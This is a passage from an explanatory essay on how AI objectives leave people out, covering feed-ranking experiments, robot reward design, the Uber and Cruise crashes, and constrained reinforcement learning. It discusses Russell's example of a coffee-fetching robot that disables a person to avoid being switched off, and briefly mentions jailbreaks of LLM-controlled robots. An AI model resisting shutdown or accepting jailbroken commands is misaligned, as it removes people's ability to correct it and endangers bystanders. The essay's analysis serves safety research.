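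Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on affective polarisation. Participants rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week, those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The true effects could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. While using the feed, participants who saw more of these posts also reported about 5 points more anger on a 100-point scale than their control group, and those who saw fewer reported about 5 points less. In a survey after the experiment, neither group's emotions differed significantly from those of its control group.

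The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD on average. On a bell curve, this would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. It had grown by roughly 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

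This result is statistically fragile. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so the usual 5% threshold would produce an average of 0.5 false positives even if the rankings had no effect. The result is more credible because all five rankings appeared to reduce polarisation, though only two did so significantly on their own. One moved compassionate posts up and outrage down, and the other added news.

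The rankings also made users' reported experiences on social media slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. This effect came mainly from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy towards the other party or support for political violence.

Removing toxic posts may make some readers feel worse. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Hiding toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of randomly chosen non-toxic posts had no effect.

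People with filtered feeds also became lonelier, and the effect on mental health was larger for those who saw more posts from ordinary users than from well-known accounts. The researchers suggest that toxic posts are often part of users' social lives, so hiding them also hides what users' acquaintances are arguing about. The study is fairly small and needs replicating, but it is a serious reason not to assume that a rude post is bad for the reader.

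### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement between the experiments may not be real. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that switching to X's ranked feed changed an index combining partisanship and affective polarisation by −0.004 SD. Their p-value implies a margin of error of about ±0.035 SD, so the experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found.

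The experiments also changed different things. A chronological feed stops ranking posts but still shows everything the user's chosen accounts post, including insults. Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of hostile posts much more directly, by reducing one group's exposure to them by 91%. Their other group's exposure rose by only 23%, yet the effects were about the same size. The amount of exposure may therefore not fully explain the effects, though the similarity could also be because both estimates are imprecise.

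Another possible explanation is that the treatments were too short, since people may need more than a few weeks to change their feelings about a party. So far, little evidence supports this. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect within a week, and the alternative rankings did not produce a clearly larger one after several months. But the two experiments changed feeds in different ways, and neither can show what happens to someone who uses a ranked feed from age 13 to 30.

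Gauthier and colleagues attribute their result to people continuing to follow accounts they discovered through the ranking. Suppose a man follows three political activists he found through a ranked feed. If he switches to the chronological feed two years later, he still gets their posts. An experiment that only switches the ranking off would show no change in his opinions, even if the ranking had changed them earlier.

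Their data fit this account. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger wish for control. The explanation also does not account for affective polarisation, which did not change even when people started using the ranked feed.

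Users' own demand for hostile posts could also limit the effect of changing the ranking. In India, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer, and they were 18% more likely to share a toxic post they saw. A survey of over 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and Kalra calculates that it could have detected a difference of 5 percentage points.

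Kalra concludes that users' behaviour depends mainly on tastes they already have. This is evidence against a strong version of Russell's claim that feeds reshape their users, at least over a month. It does not rule out slower changes, or the possibility that years of personalised posts helped form those tastes. None of these experiments tested whether a feed makes people more predictable.

The experiments may miss larger effects because they change the feeds of only a few people scattered across a platform. In Kalra's experiment, only 1% of users had random feeds, so people who wrote hateful posts still reached almost all of their usual audience and had no reason to stop. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the ranking across a whole platform would reduce polarisation more, because writers would adapt to the new incentives. Their experiment also could not change feeds on phones, where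 people do most of their browsing. Both arguments are plausible, but to test whether writers would adapt, a platform would have to change the ranking for everyone in some communities and compare them with others.

The 2022 experiment with hidden toxic posts gives some evidence that filtering a user's feed also affects other people. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that users with filtered feeds wrote posts and comments that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Their readers therefore benefited without taking part in the experiment.

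Evidence is weakest for bystanders who do not use the platform, such as the waitress in the insulting post. These experiments recorded what users saw, did and felt, but none followed the people whom the posts were about. Kalra counted posts that attacked Muslims but did not measure what happened to Muslims afterwards. She cites research by Müller and Schwarz in which reductions in social media use led to fewer hate crimes against immigrants. This is evidence that social media use can harm people outside the platform, but it does not show whether the way a feed ranks posts contributes to that harm.

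## What robots are told to optimise and whom they can hurt

A person injured by a robot is usually easier to identify than a bystander harmed by a feed, and the robot's logs may record what its software calculated in the seconds before the injury. Investigators can therefore ask how much of the harm came from the robot's objective, from faulty perception or from the organisation that deployed it.

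### Three ways to give a robot its objective

Many mobile robots choose their route with a planner, a program that generates possible paths and gives each one a cost. A simple cost function is

cost = w₁ × time + w₂ × distance + w₃ × jerkiness,

where engineers choose the weights. The planner discards any path that would hit something and takes the cheapest of the rest.

Suppose a hospital's delivery cart comes up behind an old man with a walking frame. It can squeeze past, 10 centimetres from his elbow, in 12 seconds, or wait for him to reach a doorway, which takes 20. Neither path touches him, so both pass the collision check, and the cart takes the faster one. The planner represents him only as a region of space to avoid, so the path's score stays the same if he is frightened, even if he flinches and falls. Engineers can add a penalty for passing close to people, but then they have to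 decide how many seconds of delay his comfort justifies.

In reinforcement learning, engineers instead write a reward function, which scores each step while the robot practises. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so designers can leave people out of either in the same way. But a trained policy has no separate collision check unless engineers add one, which is why the delivery robot could learn to bump into everyone in its way.

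A reward function can also endanger people by rewarding a style of driving rather than its results. Knox and colleagues found such reward functions in at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. One penalised changing lanes, which probably keeps driving steady most of the time but also discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian at the roadside is behaving unpredictably.

The newest robots take instructions in ordinary language, which a language model turns into actions. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to "clean the kitchen". The person giving this instruction expects the robot not to mix bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas, but would never think to say so. The instruction also doesn't mention the child doing homework at the kitchen table, who could breathe the gas.

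If an instruction leaves someone out, a language model may still take them into account, unlike a system that only minimises a cost function. The model has learned from text people wrote, including many warnings about bleach, so it may fill in what the speaker left out, but only tests can show how reliably it does so.

### The crash rate a reward function would accept

Including a harm in the objective does not help much if the designers give it too little weight. Knox and colleagues found a way to measure that weight in research on self-driving cars. They compared the total reward a car would receive for reaching its destination, for crashing halfway, and for never leaving its parking space. Presumably everyone would rank the successful drive first and the crash last.

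Knox and colleagues could score nine reward functions this way, and seven of them gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. One of the seven, which came with the widely used driving simulator CARLA, gives the car 1 point for every metre of progress. They calculated that a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route collects about 501 points, while a parked car gets none. The car loses 2 points for leaving its lane but, by their estimate, only 0.00002 points for the collision damage.

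For the other two functions, Knox and colleagues worked out how many crashes would make driving no better than staying parked. If p is the probability that a drive succeeds and G is the total reward, the break-even point is where

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

One function, for a car turning left at a junction, gives 0.8 for a successful turn, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for staying put until time runs out. The equation gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.83, which is five successful turns for every crash. Since the turn is only about 20 metres long, a car that crashed every 110 metres would score as well on average as one that stayed put. Under the stricter function, the figure is about one crash per kilometre.

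Knox and colleagues estimated how often 16- and 17-year-old Americans crash when driving drunk. Even under the strictest reward function, a crash rate 2,000 times higher than that would be acceptable. That implies that drunk teenagers drive about 2,000 kilometres between crashes and, by the researchers' estimate of how much alcohol raises the risk, that sober ones drive about 75,000.

A successful drive still earns more than a crash under every function, so these scores do not mean that the cars learned to crash on purpose. But the small penalty for crashing matters when driving safely takes longer. In the junction example, the car loses 0.05 points for each second, and a crash scores 10.9 points less than a successful turn. A policy that maximised this reward would crash one extra time in every 218 turns if that saved one second on each turn.

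The crash penalty in the CARLA reward function would have to be about 75 million points to hold a policy to a sober teenager's crash rate. Researchers have a practical reason to avoid such penalties. A policy crashes constantly when it starts to learn, so a huge penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

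The calculations assume certain speeds and route lengths, but no plausible correction would close a 2,000-fold gap. A more important limitation is that these functions come from research, and one was for a racing game. Companies that run driverless cars generally keep their cost functions secret, so we can't infer that cars on public roads weigh crashes this badly.

The way researchers write reward functions makes such errors hard to catch. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They trained a policy, watched it drive and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. This catches blatant failures, but Knox and colleagues suspect that teams then train the final version for longer than any they had tried. That would optimise the reward function harder than anyone has checked, and harder optimisation made the simulated cars stop merging.

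### Limits that apply whatever the objective

Most working robots have constraints as well as a score to maximise. Without those constraints, factories would be far more dangerous. Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as staying out of a set of unsafe physical states. Let x be the positions and speeds of the robot and everything around it, and let U be the set of states in which someone could get hurt. The controller must keep x outside U at all times.

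For industrial robots, the main source of such limits is ISO 10218, an international safety standard. Its 2025 revision, the first since 2011, incorporated the rules for robots that work beside people, which had been in a separate technical specification since 2016. Under one of these rules, a robot must keep enough distance from a worker to stop before making contact.

Suppose a robot arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to stop. Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so a worker approaching the arm could cover 0.8 metres in that half-second. The arm travels 0.1 metres before it starts braking and 0.2 while it brakes. It therefore has to start reacting when the worker is 1.1 metres away, plus a margin for sensor errors.

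Another rule allows contact but limits how hard the robot can press. The 2016 specification limited steady force on the chest to 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase.

A packing robot that obeys these rules will stop for a worker who walks up to it, even if its objective counts only boxes per hour. This is strong evidence that a robot won't necessarily hurt people its objective leaves out. Many robots operate under constraints, and those constraints provide most of the protection for people.

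ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, but not cars or robots used on pavements or in homes. It also relies on someone predicting, in a risk assessment, who will come near the robot and what they will do. A rule about keeping a distance from people works only if the sensors detect them.

Engineers can also impose a limit that protects something other than people, as Uber did with the brakes of its test cars.

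### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit Elaine Herzberg at 63 km/h and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

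The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. Braking at 1.8 m/s², about a quarter of the maximum the software could command, would have stopped the car in that distance. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

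The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It limited the car's deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real. The delay was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted her.

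When the second was up, the software could brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

Under the limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, which is longer than the time left. By a rough calculation that ignores any delay in the brakes, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 56 km/h instead of 63 if it had started braking at once within both limits, and at about 28 km/h, a speed that most pedestrians survive, if it could have gone straight to 7 m/s².

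Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by KQED, described the aim as "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The concern may have been safety rather than comfort, since a car that often brakes hard for nothing puts the people behind it at risk. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber car.

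The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action can be reasonable in an experimental system, but it criticised Uber for also removing other protections. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, the car with this braking on avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not handle commands from both.

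The operator was the last protection, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's safety culture, because the company had stopped sending a second operator five months earlier and rarely checked the videos that would have shown staff using their phones.

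The crash began with a failure of perception, because a car that had tracked Herzberg correctly would have stopped gently under the same braking rules. Those rules then removed most of the remaining chance to protect her. Uber's software was designed to avoid hitting people, so the error was different from leaving bystanders out of the objective. The software gave a limit on braking priority over avoiding a collision, and it treated a slow collision as no better than a fast one.

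Uber probably bears the most responsibility. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had reported people crossing away from crosswalks. It knew its software would make mistakes, yet it relied on one person to catch them. Uber was evidently able to fix the system. When testing resumed nine months later, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It also phased out the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, account for people crossing anywhere, and brake hard even if that would only make a crash less severe.

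### A pedestrian beneath a Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi owned by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its software was designed to minimise "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision by either pulling over or staying put, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. In this case, the software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so it chose to pull over. It also misjudged the car's position. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, as Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi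 struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports, so there was little reason to move it.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the failure of perception in this account is only part of the explanation for the harm. His *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) argues that the car should not have moved without establishing where the pedestrian was. Its software had tracked her until shortly before the impact, and one of its cameras showed her legs throughout. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still dragging her. A rule requiring the car to wait for them before moving would have prevented the injuries from dragging, even with the collision misclassified.

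Koopman suggests that Cruise's engineers may have been too eager to clear the road because people had criticised the company for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic. If so, the design penalised disrupting traffic but gave too little weight to the risk of driving over an undetected person. This is his inference about the engineers' motives, and the investigators did not establish it.

The dragging was a side effect, because it did not help the car reach the kerb. It actually hindered the car: the woman's trapped body made a wheel spin, the software registered a fault, and the car stopped. If the car had not stopped then, it might have dragged her for 30 metres.

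Koopman also criticises what the car did before the collision. The car accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h as the woman first walked across its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it reached her. The prediction was correct, and a collision check based on predicted positions would have found nothing wrong. But California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk, because people do unexpected things. When the other vehicle hit her and threw her back into the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi could still have avoided hitting her by braking immediately, but it sped up slightly instead.

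The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated Cruise after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians. It also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks, so this behaviour may not have been isolated.

Cruise's management failed badly after the crash by not volunteering to regulators that the car had dragged the woman. That failure didn't cause her injuries, but an earlier decision may have contributed to them. Koopman argues that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too soon and that one in the car could have prevented the dragging. He relies on reports that Cruise commissioned, and he advises readers to assume that they show the company in the best possible light.

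Faulty perception and a missing constraint therefore both contributed to the harm. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 16 million to 160 million kilometres. It said the car would have stayed where it was with the new software. The recall report describes the change only as an update to collision detection and does not specify whether the car must now account for everyone nearby before it moves.

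### Delivery robots that block the pavement

A robot can harm people on a pavement by staying still, even though that would have been the safe choice in San Francisco. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a delivery robot stopped on the ramp she needed to reach the pavement. She wrote that it left her stuck in the street as the lights changed. The university temporarily suspended its trial of the robots, which belonged to Starship Technologies. In September 2025, a widely shared video from West Hollywood, California, showed a robot made by Serve Robotics moving in front of a man on a mobility scooter and stopping.

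The evidence for these cases comes mainly from the people affected and the companies' replies, so it is weaker than the evidence for the two car crashes, where investigators had detailed logs. Outsiders also don't know what the robots' planners minimise, so any diagnosis is tentative.

The Pittsburgh case looks most like a true omission. A robot standing still on a ramp breaks no limit on speed, force or distance. If its objective covers only prompt delivery, the ramp is a good place to wait, because the robot can set off as soon as the road is clear. It could detect the wheelchair perfectly, and its objective still wouldn't require it to move. A simple constraint would help, such as marking every ramp on its map as a place where it must not stop. But somebody has to think of that constraint, so if the company did not consult wheelchair users, the failure is partly organisational.

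The West Hollywood case is harder to judge. The robot may have stopped because it detected the scooter and followed a rule to halt near people. Such a rule can leave a wheelchair user stuck. On a pavement 1.5 metres wide, a robot 60 centimetres across and a wheelchair 70 centimetres across have 20 centimetres to spare. If the robot stops in the middle, the wheelchair can't pass on either side. The robot would have to move aside while someone is close to it, which a strict rule to stop would forbid.

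### Whether a robot notices what nobody mentioned

A general-purpose robot can do harm without moving too fast, pressing too hard or getting in the way. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot handing a whole blueberry to a one-year-old, who could choke on it even if the robot stayed within every physical limit. They call avoiding such harms semantic safety, because recognising them depends on what objects mean and how people use them.

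They argue that engineers cannot handle these hazards the way they handle collisions, where distances and speeds are enough to describe the unsafe states. For the blueberry, the description would have to include the child's age, the size of the fruit and how likely the child is to eat it. The harm may also come much later than the action, as when a robot leaves a blanket on a heater that somebody turns on that evening. Like Amodei and colleagues, they doubt that anyone could list every such case in advance. Their position paper presents no tests of its own, but its examples make the point convincingly.

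*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, the best-known test of semantic safety. The researchers used AI models to turn real scenes and hospital injury reports into descriptions and images of undesirable situations, then asked models whether particular actions would be acceptable. They also gave some models a "constitution", a list of rules for the robot to follow, of which Asimov's laws are a short, abstract example. They had models write these constitutions by summarising rules that would prevent the undesirable situations, then amend the rules to handle difficult exceptions.

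With its best constitution, a model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with no rules or with rules written by people. The remaining disagreements, nearly one question in six, don't measure how often a robot would hurt people, because the benchmark contains far more dangerous situations than an ordinary day in a kitchen does, and some of the disagreements may be about matters of taste.

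It is also easier to agree that an action is dangerous than to notice the danger while doing something else. Two other benchmarks test models that carry out household tasks in simulation. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), which has 750 tasks, the most cautious system refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. But the danger in these tasks is in the instruction itself, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a robot will refuse, and the models it tested are now old.

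*IS-Bench* (2025) comes closer to the kitchen example. Its 161 simulated scenarios contain 388 hazards, some of which appear only as the robot works, and it checks whether the robot takes the right precaution at the right moment. For instance, a robot should turn off the stove after cooking, even if nobody asked it to. The models it tested often missed such precautions. Prompting them to reason first about safety helped, but they then often failed to complete the task.

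None of these scores comes from a robot handling real bleach or stoves because, as Sinha and colleagues explain, testing dangerous situations in the real world is dangerous, slow and expensive. Researchers have tested physical robots that use language models, notably in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2025), where they got the robots to accept harmful commands using prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. That is a different problem from a hazard that nobody thought to mention.

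A robot's actions could differ greatly from its answers. Sinha and colleagues describe robots that produce a sensible plan but carry it out badly, such as one that correctly decides to pick up a bag of crisps and then crushes it. They also warn that a robot's actions can contradict its stated reasoning. A model could therefore score well on written questions about blueberries while the robot it controls hands one to a baby.

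Better judgement would not help a robot avoid a hazard that its sensors cannot detect. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot with no sense of smell could pour spoiled milk even if its model can identify drinking spoiled milk as unsafe.

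## Adding constraints to the objective

The obvious remedy for an objective that leaves people out is to add something that protects them. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2019 Facebook thread with Russell that any sensible designer would do this. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

Russell described a decision problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Somebody nearby might switch the robot off, and it can press a button that disables that person. Pressing the button maximises the robot's expected reward, however unlikely the person is to switch it off. If fetching the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, pressing the button raises the expected reward from 0.99 to 1.

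LeCun did not dispute the mathematics. He thought a designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine such an objective without "safeguard terms", and compared it to building a car without brakes. In Russell's example, a penalty of 0.02 for pressing the button would be enough. LeCun also wanted designers to be able to add terms whenever unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. For example, he said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

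Russell replied that this proved his point. Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reaches billions of people, and then had to replace it.

The history of Facebook's feed partly supports both men. The company could change its objective, as LeCun said. But the objective it adopted in 2018 gave comments a high weight, and its own researchers warned that this rewarded outrage, so the new objective needed correcting too. Correcting an objective also doesn't help the people it has already harmed. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the thread, worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes will do more harm and leave less time to react.

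Tony Zador, LeCun's co-author on the article under discussion, objected that a robot would rarely gain by attacking people, because they might retaliate. That may be true of the coffee robot, but the risk of retaliation only protects people who can retaliate, and the waitress in the insulting post has no way to retaliate against the feed.

Russell compared the quantities left out of an objective to externalities, the economists' term for costs that a business imposes on others. A government can measure pollution and tax it, but he thought it would be very hard to put a price on manipulating people's preferences. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether designers can identify and measure the harms in time. If they can, they may be able to prevent a harm while giving up surprisingly little.

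### What protection costs the feed

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example feed, maximising ad revenue (A) plus the quality of engagement (B) drove diversity (C) and community well-being (D) to zero. The table shows what happens if the designers keep the same objective and budget but add constraints.

| Constraint | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |
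| D at least 1 | 7.04 | 7.04 | 0 | 1 | 14.07 | 15.1 |
| D at least 5 | 6.12 | 6.12 | 0 | 5 | 12.25 | 17.2 |
| C and D at least 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| D at least 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Requiring D to be at least 5 raises utility from 14.1 to 17.2, but diversity stays at zero because it has no constraint. Requiring both D and diversity to be at least 5 restores utility to its maximum of 20.

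The first unit of well-being costs the feed only 0.07 of its proxy score, or half a per cent. The next units cost more. When C is zero, the proxy score is √(2(100 − D²)), so tightening the limit on D lowers the score at a rate of

√2 × D / √(100 − D²).

This rate is the shadow price of the constraint. It is zero when D is 0 and about 0.82 when D is 5. If C is also 5, the shadow price of D is exactly 1, which is what a unit of well-being is worth to people, so tightening the limit further would lose as much as it gained.

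In this model, the last bit of damage gains the feed almost nothing, so even a loose limit prevents the worst of it with little loss to the feed. But if the limit is so tight that D has to be above about 9.4, people are worse off than with no constraint, because the feed has too little left for anything else.

The first unit of well-being reduces the proxy only slightly because of the budget's shape. If the budget were A + B + C + D ≤ 20, the first unit would reduce the proxy as much as the last. Protecting well-being may also reduce engagement more than slightly in real feeds, since hiding the most toxic 7% of content reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 9%.

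### When a gain outbids a penalty

Designers could get the same result without a limit by adding 0.82 × D to the feed's objective. The feed would then settle at a D of about 5, because the weight on D equals the limit's shadow price. But designers would have to know the right weight and keep it up to date. If the company decided that ad revenue and engagement were worth twice as much, the feed would maximise 2A + 2B + 0.82D, and well-being would fall to about 2.8, whereas a constraint would hold it at 5.

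A penalty can stop protecting people from a robot in the same way. Suppose the robot's route through someone's personal space takes 10 seconds and the way round takes 13. If the robot is penalised 1 point for each second and 4 points for intruding on the person, the short route totals 14 and the long one 13, so the robot goes round. At lunchtime the company doubles the penalty for each second. The short route now totals 24 and the long one 26, so the robot goes through. Nobody decided that the person's comfort mattered less, but saving three seconds now outweighs the penalty for intruding.

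A constraint against entering the person's space rules out the short route under either penalty. OpenAI has made a similar case for constraints. Packt Hub quotes it as saying that with them, "we don't have to pick trade-offs—instead, we pick outcomes". An engineer may well find it easier to decide that a robot can bump into someone at most once in 10,000 trips than to decide how many seconds a bump is worth.

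Still, a constraint does not remove the trade-off. If a gate is locked and the way round now takes an hour, the constraint makes the robot go that way to avoid brushing past one person, whereas most people would say "excuse me" and squeeze through.

### Training a robot to stay within a limit

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually write the limit into a constrained Markov decision process. Let r be the reward and h the harm at each step. The system looks for the policy that maximises

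E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] subject to E[h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …] ≤ d,

where E is the average over many runs and d is the most harm the designers will accept. Many versions also give later steps less weight.

A common way to solve this is to let the computer find the price of harm, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ:

1. Run the current policy many times and measure its average harm, H.
2. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus λ times harm.
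3. Change λ to λ + η(H − d), where η is a small step size, or to zero if the result is negative.
4. Repeat until the policy and λ stop changing.

For example, suppose d is 25 and η is 0.01. If the policy does 45 units of harm on average, λ rises by 0.2 and the penalty per unit of harm increases. If the average drops to 15, λ falls by 0.1 and the policy can take more risks. Once λ settles, it is the shadow price of the limit. So the method still uses a penalty, but adjusts it automatically until the policy meets the limit.

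The adjustment can overshoot, because λ keeps rising while harm is above the limit. By the time harm falls below the limit, λ may be so high that the robot hardly moves. Then λ drops and the harm returns. *CSPO* (2026) is an attempt to reduce these swings without losing reward.

In 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, an early set of tests for such methods, in which simulated robots had to respect safety constraints while they were still learning. Later papers, such as *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), used its limit of 25 units of harm per episode. In the paper accompanying *Safety Gym*, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei concluded that the field needed stronger or better-tuned algorithms. In theory, constrained policy optimisation keeps every update to the policy safe, but *Improving Safety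 in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) reports that approximation errors prevented it from fully meeting its limits in the harder environments.

A policy that meets its limit can still do severe harm, because the limit applies to an average. Suppose a robot may do an average of 1 unit of harm per trip, where brushing against somebody counts as 1 unit and breaking somebody's hip counts as 1,000. A robot that brushes against one person on every trip meets the limit, and so does one that breaks a hip on every thousandth trip and otherwise touches nobody.

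An average can also hide harm that is concentrated in one group. Suppose 1% of the people a robot meets use wheelchairs. If the robot is allowed to block the path of 1% of the people it meets, it can block every wheelchair user and stay within the limit.

### Robots that follow instructions

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the multiplier method to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained it in simulated homes and compared it with FLaRe, which trains such models only to do the task well.

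| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, with constraints | Harm per attempt, FLaRe | Harm per attempt, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82% | 87% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91% | 93% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 61% | 64% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total harm fell by 84%, and the robot succeeded slightly more often. This is good evidence that constraints need not make a robot worse at its job. Some of the improvement in success may come from the kind of harm involved, since a robot that stops getting stuck in corners will also find more objects.

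The measure of harm is itself a proxy. Zhang and colleagues counted five hazards: getting stuck or colliding in corners, hitting obstacles the robot had seen earlier, damaging fragile objects, knocking down precariously placed ones, and touching dangerous equipment. None of these is an injury to a person, though some could lead to one. The scoring also oddly treats a ten-step collision in a corner as ten times worse than knocking a knife off a table, because the collision adds 1 to the score at every time step and the knife adds 1 in total.

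The robot that had to find an object and pick it up still caused 8.1 units of harm per attempt. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) tested the same method under a stricter standard, counting an attempt as successful only if the robot reached the goal without a single violation. The method succeeded in 59% of navigation attempts and 34% of attempts to fetch an object.

Tayal and Nambi think the remaining violations come partly from limiting the average. They instead check, for each situation, whether the robot can still stay safe from there on. Suppose a cart travels at 2 metres per second and needs 1 metre to brake to a stop. If a person is standing 80 centimetres ahead, the situation is already unsafe, because the cart has not hit anyone yet but no action can prevent a collision. The safety value of a state is the smallest safety margin the robot will ever have from then on if it does its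 best to stay safe. A negative value means it will break the limit whatever it does.

A second neural network learns to estimate this value. If the robot's intended action is safe by this estimate, training improves only the robot's performance of the task. Otherwise, training only teaches the robot to get back to safety. In one test on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi used the same estimates in an ordinary penalty instead, and the rate of success without violations fell from 54% to 33%.

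Their method did less harm than Zhang and colleagues' method in all five of their simulated environments. They report an average reduction of 57%, though the percentages in their results average about 48%. Violation-free success rose from 37% to 50% on average, so the robot still failed or broke a limit half the time. They have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

The way Tayal and Nambi measured harm also affected the results. They had an AI model rate each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was and how much room the robot had to manoeuvre. Replacing these ratings with a signal that recorded only whether the robot had collided reduced harm to the TurtleBot's surroundings by more than half, but it also cut violation-free success from 54% to 31%. They explain that the collision signal gives no warning as an obstacle gets closer, so the system treats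 too many safe situations as dangerous. A robot arm had the same problem. But on the fetching task, the collision signal gave a higher success rate, so better information about near misses doesn't always help.

### Checking every action before the robot takes it

Training makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out. *VLSA* (2025) criticises Zhang and colleagues' approach for treating safety as a soft objective and adds a separate layer that enforces constraints while the robot is working. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the general procedure, in which a filter receives the robot's current state and proposed action, and passes on a safe action.

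Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive when state x is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter picks the action u closest to the desired one, u*, that stops h from falling too fast:

minimise ‖u − u*‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh,

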